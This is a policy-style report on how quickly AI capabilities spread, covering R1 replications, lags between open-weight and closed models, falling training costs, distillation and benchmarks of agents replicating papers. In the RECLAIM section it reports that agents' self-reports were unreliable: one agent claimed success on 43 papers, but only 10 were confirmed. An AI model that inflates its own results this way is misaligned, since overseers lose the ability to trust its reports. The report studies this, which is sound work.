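Anyone with enough hardware could download and run R1 on the day it came out. The replications were attempts to find out how to make such a model. DeepSeek had left many of the settings unpublished, so outsiders had to guess them. Epoch AI, for example, assumed from DeepSeek's earlier work that the model made 64 attempts at each problem. The *Nature* paper gave the real number, 16, eight months later.

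*TinyZero* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) was online by 24 January, four days after R1. It applied reinforcement learning to small Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had released openly, and reports that a model with three billion parameters learned to search for solutions and check them. The cost was under $30. A model with half a billion parameters failed to learn to reason, as one would expect if a model must sometimes succeed before it can improve.

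The press overstated this result. The Independent reported in *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* that the Berkeley researchers claimed to have replicated R1. The project's own description limits the claim to R1-Zero on two tasks, multiplication and Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. This partial replication confirms the basic mechanism on a very small scale, but a model that has learned Countdown can't do most of what R1 does.

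Hugging Face began a broader project, Open-R1, within days of R1's release. By 4 February, two weeks after the release, the team had implemented DeepSeek's algorithm and published a script for running it, Hugging Face researcher Lewis Tunstall told Meyer. Other people were already using the script on different models. The team was still working on a substitute for DeepSeek's unpublished training data.

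Comparing such projects' models with DeepSeek's own distilled models shows most clearly how far the projects got. Zhang and colleagues collected the figures below from the projects' reports. The table lists model sizes in billions of parameters because the fair comparison is between models of the same size.

| Project | Training examples | Model size | AIME 2024 score | DeepSeek's distilled model of that size |
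|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | 32 | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 32 | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 32 | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 32 | 63.3% | 72.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | 32 | 57.1% | 72.6% |
| Open-R1 | 220,000 | 7 | 36.7% | 55.5% |
| Synthetic-1 | 894,000 | 7 | 30.0% | 55.5% |

At 32 billion parameters, Light-R1 and AM matched DeepSeek's distilled model. AM is the closer comparison in that it began from the same base model as DeepSeek's. Light-R1 began from a version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and such versions tend to learn faster. But AM, unlike Light-R1, does not report a proper check for test questions in its training data, so its score may be too high. Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, so both projects reached this level within about four months of R1, and possibly much sooner.

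The smaller models fell well short of DeepSeek's. Open-R1's scored almost 19 points lower, though both projects started from a model that specialised in mathematics. More examples would not necessarily have helped, since Synthetic-1 used four times as many as Open-R1 and scored lower, although it started from a general-purpose model. A project can therefore match DeepSeek's score at one model size without having recovered its full recipe.

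LIMO achieved a partial replication with only 817 examples. AM used about 1,700 times as many and scored 15.6 points higher. LIMO's developers chose their examples carefully from tens of millions of candidate problems, so even this small dataset took a lot of work to build. Still, a developer that wants to prevent this sort of copying would have to hide almost all of its model's reasoning, because a few hundred good examples can teach another model a great deal.

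All of these projects started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and trained it on R1's solutions, although LIMO also drew on human experts and other models. The fine-tuning half of the replication effort therefore shows how well R1's reasoning transfers to other models, but it is much weaker evidence of whether anyone could have produced that reasoning without R1.

The reinforcement-learning half is better evidence of independence. Zhang and colleagues list 15 models that other groups trained this way. Three started from DeepSeek's distilled models, and a fourth, Light-R1's, started from a model the project had itself fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Ten started from Qwen2.5, and the last from the Chinese company Xiaomi's own base model. So 11 of the 15 started from models that had not been fine-tuned on R1's output, and the method worked for them too. But ten of those 11 relied on Alibaba,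 which had paid for the expensive part of the training and given away the result.

The largest of the 15 had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1. By the strict standard Rethink Priorities used for GPT-3, nobody in the survey had fully replicated R1 by May 2025. Cost is probably not the whole explanation, because V3's base model was free to download and DeepSeek spent only $294,000 on training it into R1. Companies that could afford this had little reason to copy a model they could download, and more reason to build a better one.

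### Comparing the three cases

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | o1 (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Method and settings; paid access | Paid access | Weights, distilled models and an outline of the method |
| Withheld | Weights, data and training code | Weights, method and reasoning records | Training data and many settings |
| Main barrier for followers | Compute, then talent | Working out the method; having a strong base model | Data for small copies; training at full size for a complete one |
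| Time to a partial replication or rival model | 7 months (Gopher, a better model but not a copy) | Under 4 months (QwQ, whose closeness to o1 is unclear) | 4 days on number puzzles (*TinyZero*); at most 4 months to equal a distilled model |
| Time to a full replication or match | 23 months (OPT-175B) | 4 months to similar scores (R1) | None by May 2025 |

OpenAI disclosed least about o1, yet DeepSeek matched it within four months, while Meta took almost two years to reproduce GPT-3 from its published method. This pattern in the last row probably reflects the different tasks the followers faced, rather than secrecy speeding up copying. Meta had to train a very large model from scratch. DeepSeek was already building a suitable base model when o1 appeared, and the additional training that turned it into a reasoner was cheap. Chips and software had also improved between 2020 and 2024, and there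 were more skilled researchers. Because the three cases differ in all these ways, they can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

Comparing o1 and R1 is somewhat fairer, since the two models had similar abilities and came out only months apart. A few strong developers built their own reasoning models after o1, while university groups, start-ups and volunteers joined in within weeks of R1's release. One researcher told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models. This fits what happened with GPT-3, where missing code delayed EleutherAI much longer than Meta. Disclosure may affect how many weaker competitors can follow more than how soon the strongest one catches up. But R1 came with weights as well as a method, so we can't tell even from this comparison which of the two brought in the newcomers.

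The three models are also unusually famous. Many developers wanted to copy them, so they probably spread faster than an average result would. Developers rarely publish failed attempts, which makes replication look easier than it is. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a company may match a result and say nothing. DeepMind, for example, beat GPT-3 with Gopher in seven months but didn't publish the result until about 19 months after GPT-3.

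## Measured gaps: how long others take to match the leading models

Several organisations now measure how quickly followers usually catch up, which three famous cases can't show. They run the same tests on many models and calculate how long others take to match the leaders' scores. They mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can use a capability once an open-weight model has it. In 2026 this largely meant comparing Chinese developers with American ones, since Chinese companies made most of the strongest open-weight models.

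### From test scores to a lag

Calculating a lag requires a single score for each model. One benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) rarely stays useful for long because models soon answer nearly all the questions correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and Epoch AI reports the average daily lag over a period.

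For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on the index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). On these scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew daily until a better open-weight model appeared.

Epoch AI's main rule is more lenient. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these samples. By this rule, the average lag for January to May 2026 is four months, compared with six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright.

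The longer figure fits the gap in scores better. The best closed model led by an average of 8 points over that period. In Epoch AI's table, the top closed score rose from 150.0 to 159.4 between August 2025 and April 2026, or about nine points in eight and a half months. At that pace, the leaders take about seven months to gain 8 points.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

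*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fits model abilities and task difficulties to the record of which models solved which tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

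### The series so far

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures lags in cyberattack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The newest figures come from Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, which collects its research on the subject.

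| Source | Open-weight models tested | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months |
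| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April and June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 report | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 report | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It rose from three months to four on Epoch AI's general index, but fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months on AISI's cyber tests. Changes this small could come from the timing of a few releases. AISI warned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in cyber skill that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that the cyber gap has not kept closing, although Epoch AI uses different tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on external data, says the general gap has narrowed over two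 years to 4–8 months.

AISI and CAISI compare release dates, which gives the lag at its shortest. At any given time, the best open-weight model available for a particular skill is typically somewhat further behind than these figures suggest.

Averages also hide slow cases. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a private set of machine-learning tasks. It took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4 on these tasks. DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after the first version of o1 but did not fully catch up on WeirdML. R1's quick match on the benchmarks in its own report may therefore be partly due to which benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

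The leading closed developers match each other much faster. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equalled Gemini 3 Pro's score 23 days after Gemini's release, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 passed both eight weeks after that. OpenAI can hardly have built GPT-5.2 in response within 23 days, so this is better evidence of parallel work than of diffusion. But the short gap matters for any proposal that one company pause alone, because its closest competitors may be only weeks behind.

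### How the choice of test changes the lag

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups have estimated how far it was behind the leading models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the programmer yaroslavvb looked for the first closed model that scored at least as high as GLM-5.2 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for cyber skills and for all fields together.

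| Who compared | On what | Comparable US model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding tests | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

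The developer's own comparison is the most flattering, as it was for DeepSeek. In its report, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with models about two months old, whereas CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly.

One explanation is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. The software-engineering results fit this. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The comparison isn't perfect because PortBench tests translating whole programs into another programming language, and V4 Pro may lack that skill. But *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern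 more widely, with public benchmarks understating the gap by almost a factor of two.

Private tests can underestimate open-weight models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the developer's own. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and confirming that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on a science test. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

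All these series also miss models that developers keep to themselves. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, so a follower's lag is almost four months shorter when counted from the release than from the announcement. Some models never appear in the series because nobody outside has tested them enough. Since developers held back some of their strongest models in 2026, their real lead over the public is probably longer than the series show. In CAISI's results for ExploitBench, for example, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, scored 41%. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, scored 57%.

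Six to eight months is a better estimate than three or four for the 2026 lag in general capability that an outsider can use. The shorter estimates rely on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI also uses a lenient definition of catching up.

### Why an old result gets cheaper to match

Followers can catch up with far less money than the leader spent because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is nearly a fourfold drop every year.

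Better chips account for some of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3x a year. The rest comes from needing less computing, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that this name is misleading, because much of the gain probably comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add material written by other models.

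Some improvements also save more compute as models grow. The same newsletter describes an experiment in which the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A follower training a small model may therefore save much less than the headline rates. But the experiment used under a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a large modern model, so nobody knows how far the pattern holds.

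Estimates of the yearly saving in compute differ greatly. The most widely quoted is 3x, meaning the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. It comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures near 3x, including a guess of about 4x from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But one of the three is based on the falling price of open models, so they don't all measure the same thing.

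*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks directly for models that match earlier ones with less compute. The estimated compute savings range from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. A small sample can produce absurd results. If two equally capable models appear a month apart and the later one took a fifth of the compute, the yearly rate comes to 5¹², or about 244 million.

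The highest estimates are for catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after the pre-training stage. For each capability level, the study finds the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute, and fits a line through them. The median of these lines gives a fall of 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60x. The author's forecast for the following year is about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

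Part of the higher rate probably reflects differences between laboratories rather than progress over time. In Epoch AI's table, xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sixteen days after Grok 4's release, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8 and used about a hundredth as much compute. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but 16 days of progress could not explain a gap that large. A trend line that starts from an inefficiently trained model will look very steep.

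Benchmark tuning also inflates the estimates, because a cheap model trained for the test looks more capable than it is. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered a rate of 16x to 26x reasonable or slightly high for benchmark scores, but too high for catch-up progress. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and says the guess could change from day to day.

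### What a $100 million result costs later

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing to train a model. If the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of *g* each year, a follower would pay $100 million / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table uses the 3x and 16x estimates for *g*, with 6x as an illustrative rate in between.

| Yearly saving | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Time until it costs $10 million |
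|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $33 million | $11 million | 25 months |
| 6x | $17 million | $2.8 million | 15 months |
| 16x | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 10 months |

Chips provide 1.3x more computing per dollar each year, which would cut these costs by a further 23% after one year and 41% after two. Salaries, failed experiments and data would add to the costs.

At 3x, matching the model after two years still takes a well-funded company, while at 16x a university department could afford the computing. Researchers can't yet estimate this number to within a factor of five, so a rule meant to keep the capability within a few large companies might work for several years or only briefly.

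Older examples favour the low end. Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about an eighth as much as the original two years later, a fall of a little under 3x a year, including the gains from better chips. But Meta was reproducing GPT-3's design, so it missed some of the savings available to a developer who only wanted to match its performance. Followers today also have more open-weight models to learn from. The 3x rate is probably too slow for a company that will use any available method, while 16x may be too fast for anyone who needs the capability to hold up outside the benchmarks.

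A model that catches up can also be cheaper to use. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well on the short tasks five months later, cost $0.28.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

If matching gets so much cheaper, one might expect small developers to draw level with large ones. Pilz and colleagues explain why this need not happen. They write a model's performance as

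*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money invested in computing, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. This has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. It also has a performance effect, because a given budget buys better performance each year, and that applies to the leader's budget too.

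The figures in the table above show how the two effects combine. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on every model and a follower spends $10 million. If costs fall sixfold a year, the follower matches the leader's first model after 15 months. By then the leader's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's useful computing. In general, if the leader spends *k* times as much and both benefit from the same yearly saving *g*, the lag is log *k* / log *g* years, which shrinks as progress speeds up but never reaches zero.

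Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumption that spending stays constant. By the estimate they use, GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. When leaders raise their budgets faster than followers, both *k* and the lag grow. Leaders also keep some methods secret, so followers don't share the savings from them. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4, so Pilz and colleagues think such savings now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

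Followers can catch up where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth very little. The same would apply to a dangerous capability that needs only a fixed level of skill. A model good enough to help someone make a particular weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere.

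The leaders' advantage still gives society some warning. Large developers will probably encounter most dangerous capabilities first, and they can use their better models to build defences before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this argument. First, some dangerous tools may not need much compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did, and similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. Second, attackers may have the advantage in some fields however good the defender's model is.

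An attacker can benefit from the defender's own work. Epoch AI reports that in one test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the corrected versions had reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, could still have been vulnerable during those days even if it had the best model.

The theory assumes that developers have only the models they train themselves, so open weights weaken it further. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. Most people who run such a model could not have trained it.

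### Distillation without a paper

Distillation could keep the lag short even if the leaders published nothing about their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic say their models have already been distilled by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

Anthropic's account records could show who asked Claude what, if it has traced the accounts correctly, but not how much the answers improved the models trained on them, because that training took place on other companies' computers. DeepSeek's explanation is that text from OpenAI's models reached its base model only through ordinary web pages. This is just as hard to check, because outsiders can't inspect the training data.

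Distillation can save a lot of training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, an early example of a small distilled language model, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the original model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute needed to train BERT in the first place. DistilBERT's developers also had full access to BERT, while a company that distils Claude through customer accounts sees only Claude's answers.

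Yet distillation probably isn't the whole explanation for fast catch-up. According to the newsletter, some studies try to exclude distilled models and those trained on machine-written text, and still find extremely rapid savings. These studies may have missed some such models, since a company that has broken another's terms of service is unlikely to disclose it.

Uneven performance might be another clue. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but fell far short of the leading US models. The article's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. That is plausible because a model trained on another's answers may learn common skills more easily than the long trial and error behind a difficult attack, and closed models may refuse to demonstrate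 such attacks. But a model built with less compute, or tuned to public benchmarks, could have the same weakness.

The dispute affects estimates of catch-up time. The lags were measured when followers could query each new closed model soon after its release. If much of their progress came from distillation, a leader that kept its next model entirely private would be harder to catch than a lag of six to eight months suggests. A leader that stopped training but kept selling its best model would not have this protection, because competitors could keep collecting its answers until they caught up.

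## Experiments in which AI agents replicate papers

Teams that follow up a major result need skilled people as well as chips, and AI agents may now be able to do some of those people's work. An agent is a language model that can run commands, write files and act on the results, often for hours without help.

How much an agent can help depends on what the original developer released. If the code is public, a follower only has to get it running, which agents are now fairly good at. If there is a paper but no code, the follower has to rebuild the method from its description, which agents do much less reliably. If the company released only a product, as OpenAI did with o1, the follower has to work out an undisclosed method, and there is little sign yet that agents can do this.

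### Running released code

CORE-Bench gives agents a paper's code and data and asks questions that they can answer only by running the code. According to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's developers declared it solved after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, than in their original setup. Correcting some grading errors by hand also raised the score. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results are known to be reproducible, so agents never encounter a broken release.

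*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, it set in advance a single number to reproduce and a limit on GPU time. A separate language model graded the attempts from logs and output files, because the agents' own reports were unreliable. One agent reported success on 43 papers, but the grader confirmed only 10.

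| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| No code, but the data is public | 13% | 15% |

The shares come from 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues checked. Today's best systems would probably succeed more often, since the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money and gave each agent one attempt per paper. The three rows contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole drop from 41% to 15%.

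Even when everything was available, the best agent failed on most papers. Some agents measured the wrong model when several had been released, and some could not install the software on the study's processors. Agents also gave up early, using on average only 29% of their GPU budget in failed attempts.

Agents have made it much easier to check many papers at once. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran a challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another large conference, ICML. This took 19 days, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single attempt by an agent isn't strong evidence for or against a paper's claims. Still, a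 rough check helps a follower decide which of the day's new papers are worth copying.

### Rebuilding a described method

The best-known test of whether AI agents can replicate papers is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in April 2025. It gives an agent one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, along with clarifications from the paper's authors. The agent must write all the code itself and may not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

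When the agent finishes, PaperBench runs its code on a fresh machine, so that it can't get credit by typing in the paper's numbers. A language model then grades the submission against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped to write. Each rubric breaks a paper's contributions down into requirements small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes, and the 20 papers have 8,316 of these in total. Some cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. The model marks each requirement as pass or fail, and the final score is a weighted average.

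The best agent in the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning, and allowed them to use ChatGPT and similar tools. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

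These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published much higher scores on Code-Dev, an easier variant of the test in which the judge only reads the code and nobody runs it to check whether the results match. The only roughly comparable early score is the 43.4% that Starace and colleagues report for o1 on Code-Dev.

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev score |
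|---|---|
| o1 (2025) | 43.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

The 93.0% on Code-Dev doesn't show that agents now replicate papers twice as well as PhD students, who scored 41.4% on the full test. With the same setup, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated across papers. Qwen also used a different judge, and its own model ranked first. The original code for almost all the papers has been online since about 2024, so newer models may have seen it in training. Agents have probably become much better at writing research code, but Qwen's figures don't measure how often that code produces the right result.

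In the RECLAIM experiment, agents that had to write the code often failed because they never checked it. In 38 of the 132 attempts without released code, the agent wrote code for the method but did not compare any part of it with the paper's numbers. Such code might look fine to a judge who only reads it, which is one way an agent could do well on Code-Dev and still fail to replicate most papers.

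Better procedures may fix some of this. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, made an agent list a paper's claims as targets and record evidence for each before it could finish. The summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* reports that the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs over four papers. That is far better than 15%, but the test was easier to pass because the agent drew up its own list of targets. Repeated runs also split the same paper into different targets, and some runs matched the paper's numbers more closely than others.

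Replication outside machine learning looked just as hard in 2025. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) split 19 astrophysics papers into 107 tasks, such as finding the most common masses of merging black holes. The agents received the data and the paper with its answers removed, but not the original code. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 19.3%.

There seem to be no published overall scores for later models on ReplicationBench, but its project manager, blogging as christine8888, gave some impressions in *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025). GPT-5 seemed more persistent than OpenAI's earlier models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at writing code that finished in time. According to the post, an agent's best attempt scores much higher than its average because one early mistake can spoil nearly every later calculation. A follower who can reliably recognise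 the best attempt could therefore do better than the 19.3% suggests.

### Recovering an undisclosed method

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give agents access to a product and ask them to work out how its developer trained it. FIRE-Bench, which *NatureBench* (2026) describes in a review of similar tests, comes fairly close. It gives agents a broad question from a machine-learning paper and asks them to rediscover the finding. But the findings are already public, so a model could remember the answer instead of working it out.

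In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was built for. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

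The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human helpers fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the same flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

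Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also already answered the questions their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, which might do better.

The task also differs from copying a competitor because the agents didn't know whether their ideas could work, so a failed test was a reason to move on. A company that has used o1 knows that some method works and can keep looking after a failure. An agent told to match a demonstrated capability would know this too, and would also have a score to aim for. These experiments may therefore understate how much agents could help recover a method. But training a model like o1 is a far larger project than the work in either of the two papers.

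### How much time withholding code still buys

Suppose a follower needs *E* weeks of engineering without the original code, *e* weeks with it, and *C* weeks of training in either case. Withholding the code delays the follower by

(*E* + *C*) − (*e* + *C*) = *E* − *e* weeks.

The training time cancels out. The table uses invented figures of 10 weeks for *E*, 2 for *e* and 6 for *C*, and assumes that agents speed up the work they can do by a factor of four.

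| | Total time with the code | Total time without it | Delay from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Agents speed up only running released code | 6.5 weeks | 16 weeks | 9.5 weeks |
| Agents speed up rebuilding as well | 6.5 weeks | 8.5 weeks | 2 weeks |

Agents that can run code but can't rebuild methods without it make withholding code slightly more effective, because they help only the followers who have the code. The agents in the RECLAIM experiment were closest to this case. As agents get better at rebuilding methods, most of the delay caused by withholding code disappears, and rising Code-Dev scores suggest that the strongest agents are improving at this.

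Weaker groups would gain the most time. If agents had made rebuilding code four times faster, EleutherAI would have needed about two weeks instead of two months to replace the missing GPT-3 code, and Meta would have needed a few days instead of two weeks. Withholding code alone would then hardly slow anyone who could afford the training.

Withholding the method itself should remain more effective for now, because followers must first work out what to build. But this delay was already short for the strongest competitors, as DeepSeek showed with o1.

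Compute remains expensive even as labour gets cheaper. Salunkhe and colleagues spent $4,835 on 396 attempts, about $12 each, and 78% of the money went on GPU time. Hugging Face offered free GPU credits to 750 participants in its challenge and had allocated all the credits by 17 July.

Compute accounts for an even larger share of the cost of big models. At Rethink Priorities' ratio of 16 to one between compute and salaries, free labour would have cut the combined cost of a project like GPT-3 by only about 6%. Agents could still speed up such a project, because skilled people were scarce as well as expensive.

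None of these experiments comes near that scale. The RECLAIM papers need at most 96 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, while DeepSeek's final training of R1-Zero and R1 took nearly 1,500 times as many chip-hours. Even at the smaller scale, agents succeeded only once in 48 attempts at the papers with the largest GPU budgets. They used only about 6% of the computing time available in those attempts, so lack of compute wasn't what stopped them. A follower trying to match a leading model would have to pay for the training and trust an agent with runs in which a mistake can waste millions of dollars.

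## Formal models: why separate actors publish, and what slower diffusion buys

Withholding a method delays followers only if every other developer that has it withholds it too. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, helps explain why developers often publish even when all of them would prefer to wait. Related models estimate how much time a leading developer gains when its results spread more slowly.

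### Two laboratories with the same result

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, have independently found the same powerful but risky training method. Each can publish it now or wait six months while specialists look for dangers. Both would prefer that they both wait and share the credit for a safer result, but if only one waits, the other takes the credit. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

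| | B waits | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A publishes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

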